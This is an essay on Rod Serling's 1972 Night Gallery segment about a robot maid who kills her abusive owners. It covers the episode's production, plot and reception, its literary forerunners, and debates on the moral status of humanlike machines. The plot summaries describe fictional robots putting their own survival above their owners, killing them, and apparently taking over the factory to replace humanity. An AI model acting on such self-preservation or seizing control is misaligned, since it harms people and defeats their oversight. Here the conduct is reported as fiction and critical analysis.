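# "You Can't Get Help Like That Anymore": Rod Serling's Night Gallery story of an abused robot maid

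## The episode: how it was made and what happens in it

"You Can't Get Help Like That Anymore" is a television story about a rich couple who beat and wreck their robot maids until one of the maids kills them. Rod Serling wrote it, Jeff Corey directed it, and the American network NBC showed it on 23 February 1972 in the anthology series *Night Gallery*. The robots pass for human, and most people would now call them androids, though the characters say "robots". The title is an employer's complaint about servants ("help" is an old American word for household staff). The story is a parable about how people treat those who serve them, and it presents cruelty to a machine so much like a person as both wrong and dangerous.

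Serling had become famous as the creator and host of *The Twilight Zone*, an anthology of fantasy and science fiction that ran from 1959 to 1964. *Night Gallery*, which ran on NBC from December 1970 to May 1973 after a pilot in 1969, leaned more towards horror. Each hour-long episode in its first two seasons contained several separate stories, called segments. Some ran for forty minutes, and some were jokes that lasted two or three. Serling introduced them in a gallery, standing beside a painting that Tom Wright had made for the story.

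### Production

Serling's name was on *Night Gallery*, but the producer, Jack Laird, ran it. Serling's contract for *The Twilight Zone* had required him to write eighty percent of the scripts, according to a 1989 essay by Roger Anker in *The Twilight Zone Magazine*. In the second season of *Night Gallery* he wrote or adapted 21 of the 62 segments, going by the credits in *The Second Season*, an online episode guide.

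The same issue of The Twilight Zone Magazine has an instalment of Kathryn Drennan and J. Michael Straczynski's guide to the series, which gives a fair idea of the working conditions. Laird disliked talking to people and preferred his office or a screening room, so he sent a young associate producer, Herbert Wright, to deal with the set and the network. NBC worried about anything too gruesome or strange. Wright remembered its executive on the series objecting to a love story about a mermaid because mermaids do not exist. The staff were supposed to keep Serling out of such arguments, but when Wright could not win one, Serling would telephone the network himself. Drennan and Straczynski thought the mermaid segment was good partly because others had hardly tampered with Serling's script, which suggests that tampering was common.

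Serling wrote the robot story as an original script rather than adapting a short story. Corey, who was also an actor, directed eight segments that season, five of them from Serling's scripts. NBC aired the robot story in the next-to-last hour of the season, after "The Sins of the Fathers", a grim period piece in which a starving Welsh boy must eat a funeral feast laid around a corpse to take on the dead man's sins. The hour had no room for one of Laird's comic sketches.

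Broderick Crawford and Cloris Leachman played the abusive couple, Joe Fulton and his wife. Lana Wood played their new maid, Model 931. Henry Jones played Malcolm Hample, who sells the robots, and Severn Darden played Dr. Kessler, the scientist behind them. *The Second Season* also lists Pamela Shoop and Christopher Law as the Fosters, a second pair of customers; A'leshia Lee as a receptionist; and Roberta Carol Brahm as "the Damaged Maid".

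Little else is recorded about the making of this segment. A blog review, B&S About Movies' *Night Gallery Season 2 Episode 21*, says the makeup gave the production trouble but does not explain how. This is plausible, since a wrecked robot with a human face is awkward to put on screen. The review may also have confused the segment with "Lindemann's Catch", a mermaid story that Corey had also directed from a Serling script and that aired six weeks earlier. Drennan and Straczynski describe a makeup failure on that segment. At its climax the mermaid had to reappear with a woman's legs and a fish's upper half. The makeup artists, Leonard Engelman and John Chambers, had little time or money, and Corey shot the result twice and thought it dreadful both times. He recalled this as his only retake on *Night Gallery*, so if the robots' makeup did go wrong, by his account he did not reshoot it.

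### The story

The fullest retelling is a scene-by-scene summary that a viewer, paulbehrer22173, posted in March 2009 among the user reviews on IMDb's *The Sins of the Fathers/You Can't Get Help Like That Anymore* page. It quotes a lot of dialogue, but the viewer transcribed the lines, so their meaning is more certain than their exact wording.

The segment opens in the near future at Robot Aids, Inc., a company that makes lifelike robot maids, butlers and chauffeurs. Hample, an amiable salesman, is giving the Fosters a tour and telling them what the robots can do, which also shows the audience how ordinary the trade has become. He has to break off the tour because Kessler wants him in a back room.

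The Fultons, who are regular customers, are there to complain. Their maids come back to the company's storeroom in pieces, and Kessler, who has run out of patience, asks them how many robots they have *not* destroyed. Hample begins to give the company's position, that the robots carry out tasks and cannot feel anything, but stops when he sees tears on the face of one of the Fultons' damaged robots, which is in the room. No one in the scene explains the tears, which could be evidence of suffering or only of good design.

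Kessler then warns Hample that new robots respond only to the data the company has put into them, but before long they develop an instinct for survival. When that happens, he says, Hample had better tell the Fultons to hit things that won't hit back. A commenter at B&S About Movies remembers Kessler also saying, probably as part of the same argument, that "Even a potato in a dark cellar has a certain low cunning about him". Serling took the line from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). The potato has no brain but still grows towards the light. Kessler presumably means that a thing can look after itself long before anyone would credit it with a mind.

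The Fultons get their replacement all the same, and the story moves to their house, where Model 931 is clearing up after a party. Joe Fulton looks her over with obvious lust, and in the B&S About Movies account he also pinches her. His wife notices and takes her jealousy out on the maid rather than on him. She is meant to have lost her looks in middle age, though the same commenter protests that Leachman is beautiful throughout. She says she is fascinated that a person can throw this "prefabricated wonder" through a window or knock it through a wall, and the worst it will do is light up and say "don't".

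She then tells the maid, "We don't employ you, we own you," in the speech that gives the parable its shape. She says she owns Model 931 on the same terms as the drapes and the pictures, and may take out a bad mood on any of them. A slaveholder could have made the same speech about property. Only the Fultons' money explains why they give the orders, since, as IMDb reviewer ccheckman notes, they look and behave like the "lower class" workers whom the robots have replaced.

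The maid keeps looking at them in silence. Mrs. Fulton asks whether she would like to register a complaint, and Model 931 says no, she was just looking. Amused, Mrs. Fulton asks what she sees. The maid's programming requires her to tell her owners the truth, so she describes Mrs. Fulton as a jealous woman who has everything and is not content with it, and whose ugliness no makeup can cover. She describes Mr. Fulton as a cruel man "lusting for everything but loving nothing". She says this to answer the question, not to insult them.

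Mrs. Fulton calls her "a vacuum cleaner on 2 legs" that needs a lesson. The maid apologises, but says her programming also requires her to protect herself from destruction. When Mrs. Fulton can't quite believe what she has heard, the maid says it more plainly, "I won't let you destroy me." This doesn't quite match Kessler's warning, because he described an instinct that the robots acquire after they leave the factory, while the maid describes something the factory put in. Two IMDb reviewers who admired the segment also differ on this point. Woodyanders writes that Model 931 is programmed for survival, while Hey_Sweden writes that the robots are evolving in ways even Kessler had not foreseen.

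Joe Fulton announces that Model 931 is going to be scrap and attacks her. She throws him, and the fall kills him. She then tells his wife that she does not want to hurt her but must survive. Mrs. Fulton attacks anyway, saying that Model 931 will survive just long enough to regret the day she was made. The maid throws her before she finishes the sentence, and she dies too. Another IMDb reviewer calls this revenge. In the longer summary, at least, it is closer to self-defence, because both Fultons attack first and the maid warns Mrs. Fulton before throwing her.

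The last scene returns to the factory, which is making more robots. A double of Kessler is now in charge. He tells callers that the factory has closed for retooling, while the robots, according to B&S About Movies, quietly send new models into the suburbs to take over the world. The double walks with Model 931 past a display of figures of Hample, Kessler and the two Fultons. He tells her how very odd he finds "Man's ingeniousness and ingenuity, and yet his incredible stupidity."

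### The figures on display

Viewers disagree about what those figures are. According to the IMDb summary, they are the dead themselves, "stuffed and mounted". Others take them to be robot copies. The shot only shows actors standing still, so it can't settle the question, but the story gives some support to the second view because the company's business is making robots that look exactly like people, and somebody there has just made a second Kessler.

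The first view still seems better. The summary distinguishes the human Kessler, on display, from the double who strolls past him, and there would be little reason to build two copies of the man and leave one standing idle. The double's remark about human stupidity also sounds like a museum visitor's comment on an exhibit, and it would lose much of its humor if the exhibit were more robots. The scene also mirrors the opening, where human customers walked through a showroom and inspected the machines. This evidence isn't conclusive, and a line of dialogue or a stage direction in Serling's script could overturn it.

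A hole in the plot makes the ending more puzzling. The maid kills the Fultons in their house, and the story then jumps to a factory where Hample and Kessler are already dead. No scene in the summary shows how this happened or how one maid's self-defence turned into a general takeover. Hitchcoc, an IMDb reviewer, enjoyed the story until the end, which left them confused. DonRocks (2014), in *Night Gallery*, a forum thread that covers the series segment by segment, found the ending "somewhat unsatisfying" and not fully explicable, but thought any viewer would get the general idea that people and robots have changed places.

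### Reception

The segment has always competed for attention with the one before it, "The Sins of the Fathers." Roughly half of the nineteen user reviews on IMDb never mention the robots because they focus on that earlier story. Several reviewers there call it the most frightening thing they have ever seen on television. Praise for the hour is therefore not always praise for the robot story. The B&S About Movies reviewer judges the episode the best of the entire series but calls "The Sins of the Fathers" probably the most memorable. The same review appears on IMDb under the heading "Best episode!", so it should not count as a second vote. However, the blog's commenter who remembered the potato names the robot story as the segment that stayed in memory longest.

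Reviewers who discuss the story rate it anywhere from superior to mediocre. Woodyanders thought it made a chilling point about machines that are "a bit too human for comfort", and Hey_Sweden found the script engaging and "pure Serling". A reviewer in 2007 was disappointed and found it predictable. AaronCapenBanner thought it a mediocre reworking of ideas from *Westworld*, but that film about murderous robots in a theme park came out in 1973, the year after the broadcast. Writing in 2017, when sex robots had become a real product, classicsoncall saw foresight in Joe Fulton's interest in the maid. All these reviewers were writing at least 35 years after the broadcast, and the story probably seemed predictable partly because there had been so many fictional robot uprisings since.

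The acting gets the most consistent praise. Almost everyone enjoys how hateful Crawford and Leachman are. Wood has the harder job, since she must play a machine and hold the audience's sympathy with very little expression. Woodyanders admires her restraint, and Hey_Sweden calls her performance "especially affecting". DonRocks credits the Fultons with making the whole segment better. He ranks it below "The Sins of the Fathers" and "The Caterpillar", the horror story that opened the following week's hour, but considers all three the series at its best. Apart from the ending, his only reservation is that the premise felt familiar. He was sure he had seen the shop full of androids before, in another *Night Gallery* segment or perhaps on *The Twilight Zone*, but could not remember where.

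## Where the robot maid came from

DonRocks had good reason to find the premise familiar. *Paradoxes of Perfection*, a chapter of the book *Artificial Women*, traces artificial servants back to Homer's *Iliad*, in which the smith-god Hephaestus makes golden women to help him work. The robot maid of popular fiction is much more recent and began as a joke about how hard it is to find good servants, which is also the joke in Serling's title.

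### The maids of the 1890s

The narrator of M. L. Campbell's *The Automatic Maid-of-All-Work* (1893) has tried every kind of servant and kept none of them, so her husband John builds an electric one. It has long arms like a windmill's and a clock face made of push buttons. It washes John's good coat because he left it on the bench. When John has just set it to remove a tramp, it instead carries his uncle, from whom he hopes to inherit, down the path and drops him in the gutter. Nobody can switch it off before it runs down.

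At one point John throws things at the machine, jars something inside it, and has to run down the road while it thrashes at him with an axe. Campbell has already explained that the machine follows the current of air behind anyone who moves ahead of it, so the chase only looks like revenge. A cow soon takes John's place and leads the machine into a river, where it sinks. The family hires a German girl, and the narrator thinks she may be the better maid.

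In Elizabeth W. Bellamy's *Ely's Automatic Housemaid* (1899), a household that has gone through ten cooks in three months buys two human-shaped automatons with pretty china faces. The husband names them Bridget and Juliana, after servants he has despaired of. He sets one to clean the kitchen, his son secretly sets the other to sweep, and the two fight over the only broom in the house. Their faces stay calm while they crack each other's heads, and the wife screams that they are alive and that someone must kill them. The inventor finds nothing wrong except too much oil, which has given them "a surplus of mental energy", and takes them back to the factory.

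Flying Cars and Food Pills, a website that discusses Bellamy's story, notes that comic inventions of that decade usually cause trouble by working too well. *Paradoxes of Perfection* connects the runaway maids with fear of fast new machinery, and perhaps of the independent "New Woman" of the time. But neither machine has a complaint against its owners. Robot maids remained comic figures for a long time, and many viewers in 1972 would have known Rosie, the contented robot housekeeper in the cartoon series *The Jetsons* (1962–63).

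### The factory and the revolt in *R.U.R.*

The play that introduced the word "robot" is much darker. The Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote it in 1920. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* says the play premiered in Prague in early 1921 and was first produced in New York in 1922. Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), in the English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, begins much as the segment does, with a visitor at a robot company. Harry Domin, the general manager, receives Helena Glory, who represents a league that wants to free the robots.

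When Helena says that her town council engaged some robots to sweep the streets, Domin corrects her and says the council bought them. Mrs. Fulton makes the same distinction when she tells Model 931 that the robot is property, not an employee. Domin also says that the company makes female robots, although sex means nothing to robots, because customers want servants, saleswomen and stenographers, and "People are used to it." When Helena refuses to believe that his typist is a robot, he orders another robot to have the typist cut open. Helena is horrified, but the typist does not object.

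The company also has technical problems similar to those at Robot Aids. Its robots injure themselves because they feel no pain, so the chief physiologist, Dr. Gall, is giving them pain nerves, solely to protect the company's products. Robot Aids could have programmed Model 931 to protect herself for the same commercial reason. Čapek's robots also suffer from "Robot's Cramp", in which a robot suddenly throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this a mechanical fault and destroy the robot, but Helena calls it the soul.

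Ten years later the robots rise up and kill almost everyone, and the people besieged in the factory argue about the cause. Gall confesses that he secretly altered a few hundred robots to make them more human. Helena admits she asked him to, because she hoped such robots would not hate people. The business manager replies that Gall altered only one robot in a million, and that the real mistake was making so many robots. Governments had also armed the robots and used them as soldiers. None of them suggests that the robots are avenging cruel treatment. Radius, who leads the attack, had a comfortable post in the library and one of the best brains Gall ever made. He says he wants to be master over people. Helena, who had saved him from destruction that morning, dies with the others.

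This is the largest difference between the two stories. Helena's kindness helps start Čapek's revolt but gains her nothing, whereas the Fultons could have survived that evening by leaving their maid alone. Čapek's robots spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do, but Serling's apparently spare nobody at the company. Even Kessler, who had lost patience with the people wrecking the robots, ends up on display beside those people.

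Serling's robots also win a more secure victory than Čapek's, which begin to die out as soon as they have won because Helena has burned the formula for making them. Serling's robots have the factory and a second Kessler to run it. The display has a counterpart in Čapek's play too, where Domin's company keeps a museum of its founder's failed attempts to make life.

Both writers use tears too. In Čapek's epilogue a young robot weeps when Alquist threatens to dissect the robot she loves. Alquist takes this as a sign that life will go on, and he sends the couple away as a new Adam and Eve. In Serling's story a broken maid cries near the beginning, and no one draws any conclusion from it. According to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, Selver considerably toned down the play's ending, so American audiences knew a milder version than Czech ones did. None of these parallels proves that Serling had *R.U.R.*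 in mind, because by 1972 he could have picked up most of them second-hand.

### Butler's potato

Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* is a more likely source. The blog commenter who remembered Kessler's remark about a potato quoted it through to the end, where the low cunning "serves him in excellent stead". The sentence appears word for word in the novel's twenty-third chapter, *The Book of the Machines*. However, the comment is the only evidence of the remark's wording in the segment, and the commenter, who discovered *Erewhon* through Kessler's line, may have taken the exact words from the book. Still, Kessler must have said something very close to them for the line to lead a viewer to Butler.

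Butler recalled in a later preface that *Erewhon* grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article he wrote for a New Zealand newspaper. The chapter presents a treatise by a writer in Erewhon, an imaginary country, who wants people to destroy their most advanced machines. He begins with the early earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust. Anyone who saw it then would have said, wrongly, that it could never produce consciousness. He argues that machines may likewise become more conscious than they are now, especially as they have developed so much faster than animals.

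He then asks where consciousness begins. A fly-eating plant closes on a fly but ignores a drop of rain, and a potato sends its shoots towards the cellar window. If someone objects that this is only chemistry and mechanics, he asks whether human sensation is anything more. Either the potato has some consciousness, in which case a machine may have a little as well, or it has none, in which case conscious people descended from things without consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones.

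Kessler can compare the robots to a potato without arguing about feelings, because even an unfeeling machine is dangerous to attack if it is strong and looks after its own interests. But the comparison does not explain where the robots' cunning comes from. Potatoes inherited theirs from many generations of plants, and Butler's machines improve as people build new ones. Kessler claims that a robot changes soon after the company makes it, and the chapter does not show how that could happen.

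Butler's writer also says nothing about mistreatment. He thinks existing machines are harmless, but he fears how fast they are improving. Another of his remarks is more relevant to the weeping robot. He says people call potatoes and oysters emotionless because neither makes a noise when someone boils or opens it. The Fultons' maids do say "don't", but the Fultons mistreat them anyway.

### Serling's earlier machines

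Serling had been writing about people and machines since the first season of *The Twilight Zone*. In *Social Justice from the Twilight Zone*, Hugh A. D. Spencer describes how a script inspired by the killing of Emmett Till, a black teenager, was changed in 1956. By Serling's account, the black character became "an unnamed foreigner" and the story moved from the South to New England. Spencer argues that Serling took up fantasy so that he could write about such subjects without interference. The story of a maid whose owners may smash her as they please can easily be read as an example of this use of fantasy.

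| Story | Who is cruel | What the machine does | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Lonely" (1959) | A prisoner at first, then a ship's captain | Keeps the prisoner company | The robot and the prisoner |
| "A Thing About Machines" (1960) | A man who hates appliances | His appliances and car turn on him | The man |
| "The Lateness of the Hour" (1960) | An inventor's daughter, then the inventor | The daughter discovers that she is a robot | The daughter |
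| "Uncle Simon" (1963) | An inventor and his niece | Takes over the inventor's insults | The niece |
| "The Class of '99" (1971) | A professor | Robot students practise hatred | A student who refuses |
| "You Can't Get Help Like That Anymore" (1972) | The Fultons | Warns them, then kills them | The Fultons, then humanity |

In "The Lonely", a convict named Corry is alone on an asteroid when Captain Allenby brings him Alicia, a robot who looks like a woman. Corry rejects her, sees that he has hurt her, and comes to love her. Allenby later returns with a pardon, but his ship has no room for Alicia, so he shoots her in the face to show Corry the machinery inside. James Wallace Harris, writing on Classics of Science Fiction in 2024, suspects that viewers in 1959 accepted the shooting as a cure for a delusion, while later viewers who have grown fond of fictional robots see it as a killing. One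 of his readers still takes Allenby's side, and Serling's script allows either response.

Of the earlier stories, "The Lateness of the Hour" has the most similar setting. Dr. Loren has filled his house with robot servants, and his daughter Jana can't bear them. She pushes a maid down the stairs, and the maid, according to TV Tropes, a fan-written website, "just smiles and gets up like nothing happened". This is the kind of maid Mrs. Fulton thinks she has bought. Jana persuades her father to dismantle the servants, who ask what was wrong with their work. She then finds out that she is a robot herself, and Loren wipes her memory and turns her into a maid.

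In "Uncle Simon", Simon Polk has insulted his niece Barbara for 25 years, and she lets him die after a fall because she expects to inherit. His will requires her to look after his last invention, a robot plainly made of metal, which gradually acquires his voice and begins to abuse her as he did. Elizabeth Erwin, in *Cyclical Abuse in The Twilight Zone* (2019), points out that the robot is polite at first and asks Barbara to be patient with it, and argues that it learns cruelty partly from her mockery. A reader, Richard Steele, replied that Simon had programmed the hatred and that it took time to emerge. Viewers similarly disagree about whether Model 931's will to survive was built in at the factory or developed later.

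In "The Class of '99", from the same season as the maid's story, a professor teaches robots to be cruel. He examines his students by ordering them to insult, slap and finally shoot one another. One refuses to kill a classmate from an "enemy culture" and is shot by another student. The story later reveals that the students are robots, built to repopulate a ruined world. In a closing speech that Spencer quotes, the top student says that they must be just "but ruthless in terms of survival". Model 931 also puts survival first, but she warns Mrs. Fulton before she acts.

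Serling had already written a story, "A Thing About Machines", in which machines punish a man for abusing them. His introduction, quoted in TV Tropes' *A Thing About Machines*, describes Bartlett Finchley as a man who looks for daily chances "to vent his wrath on mechanical contrivances". Finchley's car chases him into his swimming pool, where he drowns. But viewers are unlikely to pity a battered television set. Serling's earlier robots that looked human, such as Alicia and Jana, were the ones who suffered. In 1972 he wrote about a robot with a human face who takes revenge as the appliances had, so that the audience could pity her and then see her win.

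### Possible influences and later relatives

Viewers have suggested other sources. Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* came out in 1968, and its androids have killed their masters on Mars and escaped to Earth. Serling could have read it, but there is no documentary evidence that he did. *Westworld* came too late to be a source, and it differs on the main point, which is why the robots turn on people. Its guests pay to shoot robots and sleep with them, but the robots revolt because of a spreading technical breakdown, which puts the film closer to Campbell's maid than to Serling's.

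Ira Levin's novel *The Stepford Wives* appeared in the same year as the segment, but there is no evidence that either writer knew of the other's work. In Levin's story, the men of a Connecticut town murder their wives and replace them with robots who love housework. *Paradoxes of Perfection* describes the novel as a satire on men who wanted to control newly liberated women. Levin's robots never rebel, and the wives are in danger. Mrs. Fulton's husband also prefers a beautiful machine, but she attacks it.

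The British and American series *Humans* (2015–18) explored that triangle at much greater length. Joe Hawkins buys a household robot called Anita, and his wife Laura fears that Anita will take her place. Joe later unlocks the "Adult Options" in the manual and has sex with Anita, who complies without expression. When he confesses to Laura, he calls Anita "a sex toy, not a human being", although Anita's maker gave her consciousness, which someone later hid under ordinary programming. Laura becomes a lawyer for robots' rights. *Humans* was an acknowledged adaptation of a Swedish series, *Real Humans*, and there is no evidence that either series drew on *Night Gallery*.

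## Is it wrong to be cruel to a machine that looks human?

In *Humans*, Joe Hawkins excuses himself by saying that Anita is not a human being, and the Fultons could say the same of their maids. If Hample is right that the robots feel nothing, the couple have only broken their own expensive property. The reviewers who call them vile clearly disagree, but the story leaves open what the Fultons do wrong. The maids may suffer, or they may feel nothing and the Fultons may be damaging their own characters. The maid may also stand for a human servant, in which case the story is about the familiar wrong of mistreating servants.

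### The tears

A being has moral status if people can wrong it for its own sake. Kicking a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog as well as the neighbour, because the dog can feel it, whereas smashing the neighbour's car wrongs only the neighbour. Many philosophers think that the capacity for pleasure and pain is enough for moral status. If the damaged maid at Robot Aids is crying from pain, then by that standard she has moral status, and the company is selling robots that can be wronged.

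A person's tears are usually good evidence of distress. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) explain why such behaviour is weaker evidence in a machine. When an injured animal acts like an injured person, similar processes probably cause the behaviour in both, because they share an evolutionary history. But a machine may act like a person only because its makers designed it to imitate people.

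Viewers can't rely on their own pity either. People more readily see a mind in things that have eyes or move at about human speed, and on television a human actress plays the robot. But Long and colleagues also describe an opposite bias: people who find it useful to treat something as an object tend to deny that it matters. They cite evidence that meat-eaters who give up meat, even for reasons unrelated to ethics, become more likely to think that animals have moral status. Hample makes his living from the robots, so his confidence that they can't feel deserves some suspicion too.

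Better evidence would come from inside the machine. People pull a hand back from a hot stove before they feel any pain, so researchers who study animals look for behaviour and anatomy that go with felt pain and not just with the reflex. For AI systems, Long and colleagues would put more weight on design than on behaviour. They would look for features such as a "global workspace", a mechanism that makes information from one part of the system available to all the others. One leading theory says this mechanism is the basis of consciousness. Other theories hold that consciousness requires living cells, which would rule out any machine without them. Still, in one survey of consciousness researchers, only 3 percent answered "no" when asked whether machines could ever be conscious, and over two thirds answered "yes" or "probably yes".

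Nobody in the story uses Model 931's own testimony as evidence of whether she feels pain. She must tell her owners the truth, but Mrs. Fulton asks her what she sees and never whether it hurts. Long and colleagues think an AI system's reports about itself could become useful evidence if researchers learn to tell real introspection from repetition of the training data. An honest machine could still be mistaken about itself, but the maid's answer would have given Kessler better evidence than a wet face.

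Some philosophers think that agency, the ability to pursue goals based on one's own beliefs and desires, is enough for moral status even without consciousness. Long and colleagues take this view seriously but call it more controversial. Model 931 has a goal, sees a threat to it, and gives a warning before she uses force. If agency is enough, the Fultons could wrong her by destroying her even if she felt nothing.

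None of this shows that she is a victim, but even a modest chance that she is one would justify caution. Long and colleagues give a toy example that assigns a 25 percent chance to each of three claims: that sentience is enough for moral status, that the right computations produce sentience, and that some AI system will soon perform them. If the three are independent, the chance that some system will soon have moral status is about 2 percent. They think 90, 50 and 50 percent would be more reasonable, which gives 22.5 percent. Nobody has measured any of these figures. Still, governments prepare for pandemics at probabilities like these, and even the lower figure seems too high to ignore.

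A society that wrongly treated vast numbers of machines as beings with interests could also do harm, by taking money and care away from people and animals or by giving political power to systems that might use it against human interests. Long and colleagues therefore reject a blanket rule of erring on the side of the machines. The Fultons' case is much easier because they would lose nothing of value by not throwing their maids through windows, so even a small chance that the maids suffer is enough to condemn the Fultons. It is much less clear that a small chance of suffering would make it wrong for Robot Aids to sell the maids or switch them off.

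### What cruelty does to the cruel

Suppose, however, that Kessler takes the damaged maid apart and proves that she never felt anything. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant faced a similar problem with animals. He accepted that they feel pain, but he thought we owe them nothing because only rational, self-governing beings have moral status. He still condemned a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work, because the man damages the kindness he owes to other people.

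Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, reduces this reasoning to two premises: people who regularly treat animals badly become more likely to treat humans badly, and people ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to do so. The character argument about robots replaces the animals with humanlike machines. The machines don't have to feel anything for the argument to work, but regularly treating them badly must make people more likely to treat humans badly. That is a psychological claim, and appealing to Kant can't settle it.

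Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, is the argument's best-known advocate. Her *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012) explores whether the law might give robot companions limited protection from abuse, as it does animals. Slashdot's *Social Robots May Gain Legal Rights, Says MIT Researcher* quotes her view that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane, and that this "logically extends" to robotic companions. She is worried about the effect on people, not the revenge that Serling imagined. "We have to figure out what happens to us if we kick the robots," she told an audience in Aspen, according to MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature*.

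In *Kate Darling on robot ethics*, Zuckerman (2013) reports that Darling also asked whether robot abuse might be a sign of deeper trouble. She pointed out that some states look into possible child abuse when someone reports animal abuse in a household. But robot abuse could be a sign of that trouble without causing it. If a man who smashes robots is dangerous to his family for other reasons, a law that protected the robots would not protect the family.

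The segment fits this second idea better than the first. Mrs. Fulton is jealous before she touches Model 931, and no scene shows the couple's cruelty spreading from robots to people. One could even argue the reverse, that the maids take blows that would otherwise land on a human being. Kessler comes close to this when he says the Fultons should hit things that won't hit back.

One reading of Kant avoids the psychological question. In *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, Svoboda argues that the usual interpretation turns Kant's ban on cruelty into mere advice. A man who feels nothing for others can still do his duty to them, so cruelty to dogs might make him colder without leading him to wrong anyone. Svoboda thinks Kant meant that people have a duty to themselves to develop virtues such as benevolence, and that needless cruelty violates this duty even if no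 human is ever harmed as a result.

Svoboda writes about living things, and critics of Darling such as Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio object to extending the argument from animals to robots. Kicking a dog is cruel because the dog suffers, so kicking an unfeeling machine may not exercise cruelty at all. Kant partly answers this objection in a passage Svoboda quotes, where he also condemns the wanton destruction of beautiful crystals. Crystals feel nothing, but Kant thought that destroying them weakens a person's ability to love a thing apart from any use for it. Model 931 tells Joe Fulton something similar when she says that he lusts for everything and loves nothing.

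### Electric shocks and a shopping centre

Experiments show how readily people mistreat robots. In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) repeated Stanley Milgram's study of obedience with a robot as the victim. In the original, an experimenter told volunteers to give a learner stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. Spencer likens the classroom in Serling's "The Class of '99" to an experiment that Milgram might have designed.

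At a technical university in Eindhoven, Bartneck and Hu asked 20 students and employees to teach 20 word pairs to a robot that could make facial expressions and shake its arms. Participants had to shock the robot after every mistake, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time. As the shocks grew, the robot moved more violently, begged them to stop, and said its circuits could not take the voltage. If a participant wanted to quit, the experimenter urged them up to three times to go on. All 20 went to the maximum of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's study that Bartneck and Hu copied, 40 percent of participants went to the maximum, and the average final shock was 315 volts.

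The participants showed compassion for the robot, but they always gave in to the urging. This is some evidence that people care less about a robot's pleas than about a person's. It is not good evidence of bad character, because the participants may have believed, correctly, that the robot could not suffer. They were also obeying someone, whereas nobody urges the Fultons on.

The second experiment used small crawling robots without humanlike faces. Twenty-five design students each spent three minutes guiding one with a flashlight. Half of the robots followed the light well, and the others struggled because one sensor was badly adjusted. A computer then rated the robot too stupid, and the experimenter handed the student a hammer with instructions to "kill" it before it passed on its genes. Seventeen of the 25 robots lost at least one piece or were almost completely destroyed, while two had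 little more than scratches. The robot's intelligence affected how many times people struck it but not how badly they damaged it. Bartneck and Hu had also planned to measure hesitation, which would have been more revealing, but the camera failed to record sound for two thirds of the students.

Darling reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* that Dražen Brščić and colleagues sent a robot called Robovie 2 around a shopping complex in Osaka, where it politely asked people in its way to step aside. Unprompted, groups of children without adults nearby blocked its path on purpose, and some then kicked and punched it. One child called it an idiot eight times. The researchers eventually programmed the robot to move away from anyone under 1.4 metres tall and towards taller people.

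Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues then interviewed 23 of the children who had abused the robot. Seventy-four percent described it as humanlike and 13 percent as machinelike, and about half thought their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. Many had wanted to see how it would react, or had simply enjoyed themselves. They resemble Mrs. Fulton far more than the adults in Eindhoven do, because she too is fascinated by how the maid's face reacts when someone hurts her.

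The character argument depends more on what the abuser believes than on what the robot feels. A child who keeps hitting a robot that he thinks is in pain is practising indifference to pain, even if the robot feels none, while an engineer who tests the same robot with a hammer is not. Mrs. Fulton calls Model 931 a vacuum cleaner, but she is jealous of the maid, as she would not be of an appliance. The argument applies to her because she treats the maid as a rival when she wants to hate her and as an appliance when she wants to excuse that hatred.

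Neither research team, however, compared how people who had and had not abused a robot treated other people, which would test the first premise directly. Svoboda mentions a substantial body of research linking cruelty to animals with cruelty to humans, but animals can suffer, and a link doesn't prove that one kind of cruelty causes the other.

### "We own you"

Mrs. Fulton's slaveholder's speech makes little sense as a remark to an appliance. It stings only if the listener could have been an employee.

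Serling's career gives this reading some support. He thought writers had a duty to deal with social evils, and he called it criminal that television would not let them. After the trouble over his first script about the killing of Emmett Till, he wrote a second, "A Town Has Turned to Dust", and had to revise that one too. According to research Spencer cites, this was the fault of sponsors and networks, which did not want to raise racial injustice while television advertising was expanding in the South. Serling was also active in the American Civil Liberties Union. In the late 1960s he gave up his usual fee for a college lecture in California because he refused to sign a loyalty oath.

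"The Class of '99" deals openly with race: the professor asks a student whether a black classmate is a "special problem", and the student replies that he might be inferior. Spencer compares that segment and two others from *Night Gallery* with the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He does not discuss the robot maid, although the Declaration's Article 4, which forbids slavery and servitude, would fit her situation well.

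The segment itself is less explicit. Lana Wood is white, and none of the viewers' accounts mentions race. The segment deals more openly with class and sex. A maid whom the husband gropes and the wife then punishes for it was a familiar figure long before anyone imagined robots. The ending also makes it awkward to read the robots as servants or slaves, because they end up replacing everyone else, which is closer to what slaveholders feared than to a plea for human rights.

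This reading explains the audience's anger better than the others do, because it doesn't depend on circuitry or psychology. But it assumes that Model 931 is really a person. A viewer who accepts this reading learns that owning people is wrong, which most viewers in 1972 already believed, and almost nothing about whether a real machine could be in her position.

### Blaming the manufacturer

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson used the language of ownership for the opposite purpose. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that people own robots completely and decide the robots' goals, so nobody should build or describe robots as persons. She thought that treating them as persons leads people to waste care and resources on machines and to lose sight of who is responsible for what the machines do. She used "slaves" to mean servants that are not people, and she later regretted the title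 because it inevitably called human slavery to mind.

On Bryson's view, much of the blame in Serling's story shifts from the Fultons to Robot Aids, which did not need to give a cleaning machine a beautiful face, a pleading voice or tears. Those features make the maid attractive to Joe and hateful to his wife, and create the doubt that stops Hample in mid-sentence. Flattery reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Anyone who thinks that abusing humanlike robots corrupts people has a reason to keep such robots to a minimum, so even those who want to give robots rights should hesitate to build the kind that would need them.

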